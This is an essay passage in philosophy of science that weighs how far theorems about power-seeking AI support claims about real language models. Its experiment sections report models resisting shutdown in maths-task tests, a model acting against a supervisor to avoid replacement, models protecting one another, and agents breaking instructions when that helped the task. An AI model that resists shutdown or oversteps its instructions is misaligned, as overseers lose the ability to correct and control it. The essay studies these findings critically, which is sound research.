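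Prediction doesn't require anyone to have observed R, so it depends even more heavily on the premise that F operates in the target. That premise has three parts. In the case of a coding agent, it is close to obvious that the agent can reach more outcomes while it is running. It is disputed whether the agent steers towards outcomes it values or acts from habits triggered by particular situations. And the claim that nothing about the origin of its goals favours shutdown is false if its developers successfully trained it to stop when told. The premise is true only if all three parts are, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them.

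Abduction infers a cause from observed behaviour. Suppose many coding agents do block attempts to close their sessions, and someone infers that F is at work. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, points out that even if situations of type A produce a certain behaviour, a case showing that behaviour may not be of type A, because situations of type B may produce it too. The agents could be imitating stories about robots in their training text, or their developers could have rewarded them for working and never for stopping. Hoyningen-Huene therefore holds that a model supplies only a potential explanation. To turn it into an actual one, someone has to show that the model is similar enough to reality and rule out the alternatives, for instance by showing that the conditions those alternatives require don't hold.

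For the coding agents, this would mean testing what each cause implies. If stories were responsible, agents trained on text without such stories shouldn't resist. If F were responsible, agents should stop resisting once shutdown no longer deprives them of anything they value. Sugden comments in a note that because segregation is common to so many different cities, its causes probably don't lie in the ways those cities differ. The same reasoning suggests another test. If networks that had learned only from games resisted shutdown as often as language models did, stories couldn't be the common cause.

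### How credible is each part?

Some of the theorems' assumptions are much more credible than others, so it helps to grade them one at a time. Here we compare them with a language model that has been trained to predict text and then trained on human feedback, in which people choose between its answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

A game with a "game over" state is fully credible, because such games exist. It is less clear what corresponds to "game over" for a language model. When a user closes a session, the same model keeps running in others, and the company can start a new session at any time. In an MDP, a patient agent that was certain to be running again one step later would lose almost no POWER by switching off. Permanent deletion is closer to a terminal state, and retraining that replaces the model's goals may be too. The theorems are therefore better models of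 resistance to deletion than of resistance to an ordinary pause.

A robot among similar rooms is also easy to believe in. Turner and colleagues consider a robot that can move reliably between three such rooms. Its position is a room number and a place in that room, so its long-run patterns divide into three matching sets. If it can stand still anywhere, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up in one of two given rooms as in the third. A warehouse with identical bays would come close to this. Real rooms don't match exactly, and they acknowledge that irregular chance events, such as slipping on the floor of one room, can make their similarity requirement hard to meet. The shutdown result doesn't need matching rooms, though, because Corollary 6.14 requires only one other state in which the agent could stay for ever. A language model has no rooms, but it can produce many different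 programs and messages while it is running and none after deletion. It resembles the robot only loosely, but it too has more possible outcomes if it isn't shut down.

The assumption of a finite, fully observed world is partly credible. A computer has a finite memory, so an agent that runs entirely inside one has finitely many possible states. Full observation is realistic for some board games but not for a language model, which observes only the text and other inputs it receives. Those inputs may not show that its operators are about to delete it, or which of its actions would prevent this, and then it can't deliberately avoid shutdown even if its goals favour doing so. The retargetability theorem is more flexible here, since Turner and Tadepalli apply it to Montezuma's Revenge with rewards that depend on what the agent observes rather than on underlying states.

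The assumption that an agent chooses optimally is credible only in small problems. A program can compute an optimal policy for eight states, but nobody can compute one for everything a language model might write. Turner and colleagues partly defend the assumption by pointing out that reinforcement learning research aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal. The retargetability theorem is a stronger response because it doesn't assume optimality.

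The least credible assumption is that training is as likely to produce one arrangement of rewards as any other. This isn't part of the theorems, but using their count as a forecast requires it or something close to it. People who rate a language model's answers are more likely to reward helpful answers than useless ones. In Sugden's terms, this assumption is Duck Bill Platypus. A more believable assumption is that any bias in training towards accepting shutdown is too weak to outweigh the count, but no MDP can show whether that is true.

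These last two assumptions are also hard to believe together. The theorems don't involve designers, but anyone who uses the count to forecast what companies will build has to imagine designers who are skilled enough to make an agent that never errs, yet have no influence over which goal it ends up with. This looks like the arbitrary mix of brilliance and clumsiness that Sugden criticises. A defender could answer that making a system capable may be much easier than controlling its goals. The mix would then not be arbitrary, but the defender's claim would need its own evidence.

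### Similarity in the respects that matter

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen call the checkerboard, taken without qualification, an incredible world. People in real cities live in clusters and on top of one another. A checkerboard and a city can both be drawn in two dimensions, but this similarity would have convinced nobody if it had been unclear whether the obvious differences affected the result. Similarity makes a model credible only when the important parts are similar, and Kuorikoski and Lehtinen think Sugden tacitly relies on robustness to decide which parts are important.

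By this standard, the resemblance between shutdown and "game over", however vivid, gives little support to a forecast about language models. The origin of the agent's goals matters much more, and in that respect the theorems' agents resemble language models least.

A second criticism is that a world can seem credible and still be impossible. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, gives the example of Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen. The story is coherent, but foreseeing the future this way may be impossible. An early twentieth-century story about a machine that disturbs the ether, a substance physicists once thought carried light, would have seemed credible to readers who didn't know that physicists had abandoned the idea. Sjölin Wirling concludes that credibility is evidence of possibility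 only if the person judging it has the right background knowledge.

Knowing the laws of nature usually isn't enough to judge whether a model's world is credible. Nobody doubted that the laws of physics allow a city to segregate when its residents are happy in mixed areas, so Schelling's model must have been about a narrower kind of possibility. There is likewise little doubt that a network that resists shutdown is physically possible, since an engineer could deliberately train one. The narrower claim for the theorems is that training could produce such a network when nobody intended it. To judge that, we need to know what sorts of goals and habits gradient descent tends to produce, and researchers still disagree about this.

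Most people know much more about robots in fiction than about trained AI systems, and they can easily imagine not wanting to be switched off. But Turner and colleagues proved the theorems partly to show that the worry about power-seeking doesn't depend on attributing human instincts to machines. If readers find the model world credible because they would avoid shutdown in the agent's place, they are relying on those instincts.

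The philosopher Julian Reiss raised a related objection, that judgements of credibility depend on upbringing, education and theoretical taste, which have no essential connection with whether a model explains anything. In reply, Sugden (2012), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, accepts that these judgements are partly subjective. An economist who thinks people usually choose rationally will learn more from a model of rational choosers than one who thinks they rely on rules of thumb. Similarly, a researcher who thinks trained networks pursue goals will learn more from the power-seeking theorems than one who thinks they only have collections of habits.

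Sugden also clarifies that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to explain something. Similarity is the basic notion, and credibility is one important dimension of it. His patterns give only "some reason" to believe their conclusions. This answers part of the criticism from Hoyningen-Huene, who takes Sugden to hold that high credibility distinguishes the real explanation from its rivals. As for subjectivity, Sugden thinks a research community earns its authority by discovering unexpected but predictable regularities, not by following rules laid down by philosophers.

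This defence works better for Schelling's checkerboard model than for the theorems. People who judge that model have usually lived for years in towns or cities, among neighbours with their own preferences. Nobody has comparable experience of how networks acquire goals, and people have made few successful predictions about it.

Hoyningen-Huene has a deeper objection to the inductive step. He says philosophers have explained the similarity that justifies induction as membership of the same natural kind, and that model cities and real cities don't belong to the same kind because their causal workings are utterly different. Sugden's original paper contains a possible answer. Biologists use fruit flies to study evolution in humans because they think flies and humans share certain fundamental mechanisms, even though flies are not simplified humans.

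However, biologists have independent evidence that flies and humans share these mechanisms. The nearest equivalent for the theorems is in reinforcement learning, where engineers commonly set up a training task as an MDP. Turner and colleagues observe that the task's MDP often represents shutdown with terminal states. For an agent trained and used in such an environment, the model and the target share this structure because engineers built it in. A language model talking to the public has no comparable connection to an MDP.

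### What the account supports

The credible-worlds account gives the most support to the possibility claim. A trained system could come to keep its options open if training happened to give it a goal it could better achieve by staying on, even if not all goals are equally likely. The support is weaker for language models than for game-playing agents, because we know less about whether language models have goals of the right kind.

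Sugden also uses Schelling's checkerboard to support a dependence claim. He takes it to give some reason to think that the extent of segregation in real cities doesn't depend on how strong people's preferences are. In the same way, the tendency to avoid death in the simplified Pac-Man game persists when the agent chooses imperfectly, which gives some reason to think that a similar tendency in real systems wouldn't depend on their choosing perfectly.

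The mechanism claim remains a potential explanation until someone rules out imitation, habit and the designers' choice of rewards. The account gives little support to a forecast about a language model, because two of the three parts of F are in doubt. Sugden's example of Cleveland suggests basing the forecast on an earlier version of the same language model instead. An earlier version is usually a closer guide to the next one than an MDP is, much as Baltimore is a better guide to Cleveland than a completely different kind of city.

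On this account, it is reasonable to use the theorems to predict the behaviour of systems designed to resemble the worlds they describe. Suppose a team trains a hundred networks from scratch to make deliveries in a simulated warehouse. Each network has a different, randomly drawn destination, and entering one particular square ends the run. If the networks learn their tasks well, nearly all of them should avoid that square. A coding agent that has learned long tasks through reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. It probably steers towards outcomes more than a chatbot does, but its developers didn't draw its tasks at random. The account gives the least support to predictions about a language model whose developers have trained it to accept deletion, because a forecast based on the count would leave out the most relevant fact about its training.

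## What follows if the theorems isolate a real mechanism, and do experiments show it at work?

Mäki's account of models is built on the idea that a model that forecasts badly can still be right about one of the causes at work. An astronomer studying the gravity between the sun and one planet assumes that the other planets exert no pull. An economist studying trade assumes that only two countries exist and each makes one kind of good. Mäki calls such assumptions strategic falsehoods. They exclude everything except the factor under study, much as a physicist uses a vacuum pump to remove the air.

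*Models and truth* (Mäki 2009) illustrates this with a model by the nineteenth-century economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen. A large town lies in the middle of an evenly fertile plain with no navigable river and no other towns. Land near the town costs more to rent, and goods from farther away cost more to transport. Each farmer balances the two costs, so the land around the town divides into rings, with one kind of farming in each. Rivers, roads and hills disrupt this pattern around real towns. But if real farmers respond to rents and transport costs in the same way, the model is true about that mechanism. Mäki holds that the parts of a model have different functions, that only some are candidates for truth, and that the modeller has to say which.

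Someone who accepts von Thünen's model in this way expects to find the mechanism around a real town, but not the rings. They still need further evidence that the mechanism is at work there. Mäki thinks a model like Schelling's checkerboard shows only how segregation could have come about. We need empirical research on cities to conclude that the same mechanism is probably at work in a particular city.

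No one seems to have published an attempt to apply isolation to the power-seeking theorems, so the applications to AI that follow go beyond what Mäki and his critics claim.

Several of the theorems' assumptions look like strategic falsehoods. Sugden had objected that many models add features to the world instead of removing them. Mäki replied that assuming perfect information, for example, seems to give people a superhuman ability but serves to remove the search for information from the model. Similarly, assuming perfect choice removes learning and mistakes, and assuming full observation removes doubt about where the agent is. This leaves the effect of the environment's structure on which action is best.

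*Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models* objects that isolation starts from a concrete environment and controls it, while modellers postulate their assumptions and look for a connection to real situations later. The theorems were developed in the second way. Mäki replies that isolation is something a finished model achieves, however the modeller arrived at it. That seems right, but the objection still points to a practical difficulty. Von Thünen knew what he had left out because anyone could see what surrounded a real town, whereas nobody has a complete list of what shapes a trained network's behaviour.

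### Is retargetability a mechanism?

Turner has written that the 2022 paper "isolates the key mechanism" behind the results about optimal policies, which is retargetability. This description is good in one respect, because experimenters isolate a factor by changing one thing at a time, and the paper does something similar. If we replace the maximiser in the simplified Pac-Man game with a minimiser, survival still has the higher count. If we give a quantiliser a base distribution that puts 99% of its weight on death, survival has the lower count. So the result depends on how a procedure responds when its parameter changes rather than on how well it chooses.

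But von Thünen's mechanism acts on every farmer, because every farmer pays rent and transport costs. A comparable mechanism that acts on a single Pac-Man is hard to find. Suppose its utility function gives 10 to the cherry, 5 to the apple and 0 to the ghost. It avoids the ghost because it wants the cherry and can't get it if it dies. This explanation is complete without the other five utility functions in the orbit. The random chooser, which also counts as retargetable, doesn't respond to utilities.

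A lottery has the same two levels. A particular ticket loses because the draw produced other numbers, while most tickets lose because most combinations of numbers don't win. The second explanation is about tickets in general and doesn't describe a force that acts on any of them. Retargetability, as Turner and Tadepalli define it, is a fact of this second kind.

The word also has a causal reading. If developers had rewarded something else, the agent would have done something else, just as a room would be warmer if someone had turned up the thermostat. This causal claim about training can be true of a single run. It explains why the agent's behaviour fits its reward, but not why that behaviour includes staying on, unless we add that most possible rewards require the agent to be running. The random chooser shows that a larger number of outcomes in which the agent stays on can produce the same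 result even when behaviour doesn't depend causally on reward.

The mechanism claim therefore contains two claims that need different evidence. The first, the *means-end step*, is that a trained system has a goal, that staying on serves the goal, and that the system stays on for that reason. Researchers can test this on a single system. The second, the *spread of goals*, is that training could have produced many different goals, without a strong bias towards those that shutdown would serve. Researchers need many training runs to test this, because it is a claim about the training process.

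A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), comes closer to isolating the means-end step. It concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not the interference itself. Such an agent reliably prevents the pressing if it prefers what it expects while running to what it expects after shutdown, and reliably causes it if it has the opposite preference. The theorem needs no permutations, because it concerns the agent's actual preferences.

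Thorstad replies that a request can change an agent's preferences. His dog would rather eat something it has found than leave it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to obey. An AI agent's preferences might change in the same way when an operator asks it to shut down, either because it takes the request as a sign that carrying on would do harm or because it cares about respecting what people want. Thornley's theorem would then not show that the agent resists shutdown. This reply assumes that the agent gives some weight to human wishes or judgement, and whether training produces such agents is part of the dispute.

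### Can the designers be added back later?

People who isolate a factor usually expect to put the other factors back. On the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's account, as Alexandrova and Northcott describe it in *Progress in Economics*, a model shows what a cause does when nothing interferes, and anyone who applies the model then corrects for the interference in the real case. This requires the cause to keep contributing when other causes are present, as negatively charged bodies push each other away even when something holds them in place.

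The means-end step may work this way. Suppose a coding agent cares about finishing its tasks and, after safety training, also cares about stopping when told. Its concern for the task still gives it a reason to keep running, and the agent might act on that reason when the instruction to stop is vague.

The distribution of goals is different, because designers, data and learning biases produce it. If we remove them all, no distribution is left for them to disturb, and counting every permutation equally puts an invented one in its place.

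The odds of avoiding shutdown depend on the number of swaps multiplied by the relative probability of the goals they produce. A defender could take logarithms, which turns this product into a sum, and argue that the count and training each contribute a part, as two forces might. But the size of each part depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose training makes Pac-Man want exactly one ending, which is death with probability 0.9, the cherry with probability 0.05, or the apple with probability 0.05. Two goals favour survival, and each is 1/18 as likely as the goal of dying, so the odds are 2 × 1/18, or one to nine. If we count red and green apples as separate endings, with probability 0.025 each, three goals favour survival. They are on average 1/27 as likely as the goal of dying, and 3 × 1/27 again gives one to nine. The count has risen from 2 to 3 although nothing about the agent has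 changed, whereas the strength of a force such as gravity doesn't depend on how we categorise things.

Even the means-end step may stop contributing in some cases. Alexandrova and Northcott studied the economists who designed the 1994 auctions of American radio licences. The economists found that causes interacted more often than not, and came to regard it as a poor working assumption that causes are stable. Training may be similar. Rewarding an agent for accepting shutdown might leave its concern for the task intact and add a second concern that outweighs it. Or it might change the first concern into something like "work on the task until someone says stop", in which case staying on after a request would no longer serve any of the agent's goals.

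### Cartwright's objection

Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, defends some unrealistic assumptions. Galileo rolled balls down a plane that he had made as smooth as possible, because removing friction let him see what gravity does. The roughness of real slopes is no objection to his experiment. Other unrealistic assumptions add structure that a model needs before anyone can derive a result from it. Cartwright thinks economists depend heavily on this second kind because economics has few general principles to build on. The result may then come from the added structure and not from the factor that the model supposedly isolates.

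Perfect choice resembles Galileo's smooth plane, but the rule for rewarding shutdown doesn't. A modeller has to decide whether an agent collects the shutdown state's reward at every step or only once. In the earlier example with three rooms, that decision alone made shutdown a thousand times less likely to be best, although the agent could go to the same places.

Sugden's reply to Cartwright about Schelling's checkerboard model helps with part of this. Cartwright pointed to a version of the model in which people always prefer more integration to less, and the pattern that emerges depends on the layout of the space. Sugden replied that this assumption is wholly different from Schelling's, so it doesn't call Schelling's conjecture into question. One can say the same about Thorstad's Dreamland, which makes more outcomes available through shutdown than through staying on. If the number of available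 outcomes is the isolated factor, giving shutdown more of them should reverse the result, and it does.

This answer doesn't work for the reward rule, which can change the result without changing the number of outcomes. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen would recommend deriving the result again from different assumptions to see whether it still holds. The retargetability theorem does this for the assumption of perfect choice, but not for the reward rule. So Cartwright's objection succeeds against anyone who uses the theorems to say how strong the incentive to stay on will be in a real system. It has little force against the means-end step, which needs only a goal that the agent can't achieve once switched off.

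### A hypothesis with a blank in it

Alexandrova and Northcott think none of the usual accounts explains how economists got from models to working auctions. The models assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and hardly any covered the sale of more than one item, while the government was selling hundreds of licences. Nobody could build one model of the whole auction, so the designers took pieces of theory and ran experiments to find out when they held. On Alexandrova and Northcott's own account, which they call "models as open formulas", a model supplies a hypothesis that a certain cause has a certain effect under some conditions, and experiments have to establish what those conditions are.

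Such experiments often concern details that theorists would never think to mention. A model may assume that bidders can't see one another's information, but a blink on a computer screen can reveal it. Researchers therefore have to test which real arrangements meet the model's assumptions.

The theorems would suggest the hypothesis that, in certain conditions, systems trained by gradient descent act to stay on because their goals require it. The mathematics doesn't specify those conditions. On Alexandrova's view this isn't a defect, since experimenters usually have to find the conditions. But it means that the theorems alone don't support a mechanism claim about any trained system, and most of the evidence has to come from experiments.

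### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known tests of shutdown resistance. It published its first results in 2025, and Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported the full study in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

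Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. It resisted 2% of the time when they gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test in 2025 to find out why models resist shutdown. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was the one that let the shutdown happen. A model that looked around first and then complied counted as a failure, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's.

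| What the model knew | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied (1,000 runs) | o3 and o4-mini complied (500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% | no figure |
| It should allow shutdown | 84% | no figure |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% | 100% |

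With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.3%, at least for that wording in that test. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often failed in the other conditions because it treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. It considered this possibility in 33% of the failures without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures with one. The DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

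Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some models still resisted. When the DeepMind researchers ran Palisade's wording in their test, it worked less well than their own wording. So whether a model resists a clear instruction to shut down depends on what counts as clear, which is the sort of detail Alexandrova expects experiments to settle.

A Palisade researcher replied that the two teams largely agreed. Palisade had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and both teams thought that the resistance came mainly from something like a drive to complete the task. He added that some prompt can remove almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard someone had to search to produce the behaviour. Palisade had found resistance on about its second attempt. He also thought that such experiments show that a behaviour exists without explaining when and why it occurs.

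The table's last row gives the most informative result for the theorems. If a model avoids shutdown because of a task, it should stop doing so once the task is finished and shutdown can no longer interfere with it. If it valued survival for its own sake, it should sometimes resist even then. All three models complied every time, as the means-end step predicts.

The explanation that the instructions were unclear predicts the same result, since finishing the task also removes the conflict between two orders. But this explanation is compatible with the means-end step. Unclear instructions explain why a model gave the maths problems priority over the shutdown, and the means-end step explains why this priority led it to avoid being shut down.

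After the DeepMind researchers published their results, one of them distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow form, a model tries to keep running because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general form, training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself, regardless of its instructions. He thought the tests were evidence of the narrow form only. A critic answered that the narrow form is enough for the theory to hold, because a model could work out for each new task that it has to keep running. The researcher replied that the distinction is important in practice, because if the goal comes from the instructions, whoever writes them can also specify that shutdown comes first.

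The theorems don't settle which of them is right about the danger, but the distinction affects what the tests can show. The spread of goals concerns what training puts into a system. In these tests, the goal came from a prompt and was much the same in every run. The tests therefore support the means-end step for some models in some conditions, but provide no evidence about the spread of goals.

Thorstad thinks these experiments support even weaker conclusions about catastrophic risk. They involve one task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and resistance was hard to remove in only one of the thirteen models. He suggests that the results for the other twelve might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of the runs in which the instructions mentioned shutdown, but without such an instruction, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

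### Resistance without a task to protect

Other experiments are harder to explain by the means-end step. In one that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon. It acted against the supervisor to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested still acted in similar ways when they had no explicit goal and the emails stated that the model replacing them would have the same goals.

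An agent that cares only about its goals has little reason to resist a replacement that would pursue them equally well. If the models believed the emails saying the replacement shared their goals, they must have resisted for some other reason. They may have valued survival itself, or imitated the many stories in which a machine fights for its life. Some models doubted that the replacement had the same goals, so they could still have resisted as a means to those goals. Others reasoned that their survival must be good for the company. Anthropic's researchers suspected a combination of causes and couldn't separate them.

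The behavior in a University of California study is harder to connect to the theorems. Fortune (2026) reported that AI models in the study acted to preserve one another, which the researchers call "peer preservation", and did so more often when they had information that other models existed in the scenario. The theorems concern an agent's own options, so they would apply to another model's survival only if that model were useful for the agent's goal. One explanation in the article is that models reproduce patterns from human writing, in which people often protect others they care about. The researchers also mention a general aversion to harming other agents. Both are alternatives to the theorems' mechanism, and either could also lead a model to protect itself.

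### When breaking a rule helps with the task

Scenarios about shutdown and replacement are dramatic, and a model may recognise them as tests or role-play. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, 2026) used realistic, low-stakes computer tasks to reduce this problem. Each task gave an agent a chance to violate its instructions in a way that would be useful for some goal. A program checked the computer's final state for such violations, and the agents' records served as a further check. Across ten models, agents violated their instructions in this way in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

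The cases were very unevenly distributed. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. Assuming every model had the same number of runs, the two Gemini models broke their instructions in about 17% of their runs and the other eight models in about 2%.

Wiedermann-Möller also varied the conditions, including whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how clear the instructions were and how much was at stake. Making the forbidden behaviour necessary for success had the largest effect, raising its rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern fits the means-end step well, because the agents broke the rules more often when their task required it.

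It also fits over-persistence, a habit of continuing to try things when an obstacle appears, which reinforcement learning on difficult tasks could easily teach. The two explanations predict different behavior when the obstacle lies in the future. An agent that reasons from ends to means might act early against a shutdown planned for later, while an agent with a habit of persistence would carry on normally until something blocked it. Wiedermann-Möller's overall rates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

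The low rate of 5.1% does not conflict with the theorems either. An orbit count gives a share of possible goals, such as two thirds, and takes no account of developers. Wiedermann-Möller instead counted runs by agents whose developers had trained them to follow instructions.

If the means-end step comes from learning to complete tasks, more reinforcement learning should strengthen it. He et al. (2025) used a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to examine whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies the same question in OLMo-3, an openly published language model. It looks at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. OLMo-3's reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is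 correct.

Comparing two checkpoints of one model is a good way to isolate the effect of the training between them, whereas finished models from different companies differ in size, training text and much else. The benchmark is less suited to isolating one cause. It has 76 tasks in six categories, and another language model scores each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, with 0.5 as the threshold. A model trained on a lot of fiction about ambitious machines could score highly by imitating it. The scores may also depend on the judge, which is why *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* reports how often two judges agree. A rise in the score during reinforcement learning would still be some evidence for the means-end step, because both checkpoints would share the same earlier training text.

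### Networks that have never read a story

The cleanest way to rule out imitation is to test networks that have learned nothing from human text. Thorstad describes experiments that Carissa Cullen and colleagues published in 2026, in which networks learned to move around a small grid and collect coins. Each game lasted a fixed number of steps unless the agent moved onto a button that extended it. Networks trained in the standard way often learned to press the button when the extra time let them collect more coins. They can't be copying characters from fiction, and nobody gave them unclear instructions. Their behaviour supports the means-end step in a setting very close to the one the theorems describe.

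Cullen and colleagues wanted to remove this tendency, and they did so by changing the reward. Their method encourages an agent to have no preference between shorter and longer games, while still collecting as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. They measured the first property with a quantity called Neutrality:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

P(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that always extends the game scores 0, and an agent that extends it half the time scores 1, the maximum. The networks scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game.

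Thorstad complains that this makes the agents less useful, since they pass up coins that a longer game would bring. The result also bears on the mechanism claim. Both rewards were used in the same kind of grid, where extra time was equally valuable for collecting coins, but the designers' choice of reward determined whether the networks tended to take that time. This is what one would expect if designers help to create the spread of goals, and it is hard to describe their influence as interference with a tendency that already existed.

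### Training on permuted rewards

None of these experiments varies the reward the way the theorems do. A direct test would train many networks in a small environment, each on a different permutation of the same rewards, and compare the share of networks that avoid shutdown with the share in the orbit count.

The eight-state environment would be enough, with the 1,680 arrangements of rewards counted earlier. Leaving out ties, avoiding shutdown is better in 79% of these arrangements for an agent that maximises average reward. The experimenters wouldn't need to train a network on every arrangement, because with 400 chosen at random, the measured share should be within about four percentage points of the true one.

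Reinforcement learning software usually gives a terminal state's reward only once, so the experimenters would have to let the agent stay in the shutdown state and keep receiving reward, or else compare their results with a different count. They would also have to recalculate the count for the discount rate they used, which a computer can do exactly for such a small environment.

If every network learned its task perfectly, the measured share would automatically match the count, and the match would show only that the training had worked. The test is informative when something could make the share differ from the count.

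Experimenters could stop training early. Shutdown is one step from the start and the rooms are two steps away, so a network that has explored little may discover the reward for shutdown first. If so, fewer than 79% of half-trained networks would avoid shutdown, and the shortfall would measure one bias of the learning process.

Experimenters could also test the networks in a new setting, as in the theorem of Krakovna and Kramar. They could train networks on permuted rewards in one set of rooms, then move them to unfamiliar rooms with an off state they had never seen. If the share of networks that avoided the off state was well below the theorem's minimum, that would be evidence against its assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. A high share would need a further check, since networks might avoid the off state only because they had never learned to go there.

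A third version would start with a network that already tends to shut down and penalise it for departing from its earlier behaviour, which would make the experiment more like the case of language models. The earlier calculation for three outcomes predicts how many of the six arrangements of rewards should overcome that tendency at each strength of the penalty. If trained networks matched these predictions, the experiment would show how strong a bias from earlier training must be before most arrangements no longer lead the network to avoid shutdown.

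There seems to be no well-known experiment of this kind, although someone may well have run a small one that got little attention. Krakovna and Kramar's own argument is theoretical. The experiments by Cullen and colleagues come closest because they train networks from scratch under different rewards, but they compare two methods of rewarding an agent rather than working through the permutations of one reward function.

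Researchers could also try the test with many copies of a small language model, rewarding some for finishing a task and others for ending the session. The hard part would be choosing which rewards to permute. A company that trains a coding agent doesn't pick its rewards from an orbit, so even a perfect match with the count wouldn't show how often real training produces an agent that resists shutdown. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of the rewards that companies use.

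## What follows if the theorems are minimal models that test claims of impossibility?

To argue from a model by similarity, or by isolating a mechanism, we need some evidence that the model and its target have something in common. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2009 that people can learn from a model without such evidence. He meant *minimal models*, which are "assumed to lack any similarity, isomorphism or resemblance relation to the world" (quoted in Casini). (An isomorphism is an exact match of structure.) These models aren't constrained by natural laws and don't isolate any real factor.

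People learn what is possible from minimal models. If someone is confident that a thing can't happen, or can't happen without a particular cause, a model can give them good reason to become less confident. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, defines learning from a model as this kind of justified change in confidence. Before Schelling's checkerboard, many people thought that racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregation. Schelling cited behaviour in restaurants, clubs and classrooms as evidence that people dislike being in a minority, but he had no evidence that they move house the way his coins move. His model still gave anyone who was sure that segregation required racism a reason for doubt. By Grüne-Yanoff's definition, someone who had never held that belief learned nothing from the model.

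Philosophers call such an account a *how-possibly explanation*. William Dray introduced the idea in 1957 to describe explanations of how something people thought impossible could have happened, rather than what did cause it. Patrick Forber later divided these explanations into local ones, which start from the actual conditions of a real case, and global ones, which idealise the object and describe a process and starting conditions that are merely possible. The power-seeking theorems fit the global kind. A local explanation would start from the actual training of a particular coding agent.

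Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use "minimal model" differently, to mean a deliberately crude model that explains why details don't matter. Fluids made of very different molecules flow in much the same way, and so does a toy fluid of particles hopping around a grid. Batterman and Rice explain this by showing that a large class of systems shares the behaviour and that both the toy fluid and real fluids belong to it. The retargetability theorem resembles half of such an explanation, since it gives the same result for maximisers, minimisers and many other procedures. The other half would have to show that networks trained by gradient descent also belong to the class.

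Grüne-Yanoff takes his examples from economics, biology, psychology and sociology, so the judgements below about the theorems are not his.

### Do machines need human drives to preserve themselves?

Turner and colleagues mention the possibility that worries about power-seeking come from treating machines as if they were human. They cite several works for this, including a 2020 discussion between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador.

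LeCun and Zador argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and that AI systems never went through that process. They ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answer, "It wouldn't." Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, later reviewed the dispute in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He points out that the article's subtitle rests on a bad inference. Evolution may produce a survival instinct, but it doesn't follow that nothing else can.

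Most of what LeCun and Zador wrote is weaker than a claim of impossibility. They say that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", which leaves open whether a system could come to preserve itself in some other way. They call it "unlikely" that machines will end up controlling people by accident. The article is mainly about domination, and it doesn't discuss whether a machine might protect itself as a means to another goal.

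That idea came up when LeCun shared the article on Facebook, in an exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun answered that he understood the argument perfectly well. He wrote that a robot sent for coffee might preserve itself on the way, but would stop doing so once it had delivered the coffee. He thought the argument mattered only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared such machines to cars without brakes, which would also kill people but which nobody builds.

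So LeCun thought designers would deal with self-preservation, not that it requires a built-in drive. He came closer to a claim of necessity later in the discussion, when he wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but in Russell's view they endanger it by maximising a fixed objective, profit. The theorems can't test LeCun's statement, because their environments contain no people to threaten.

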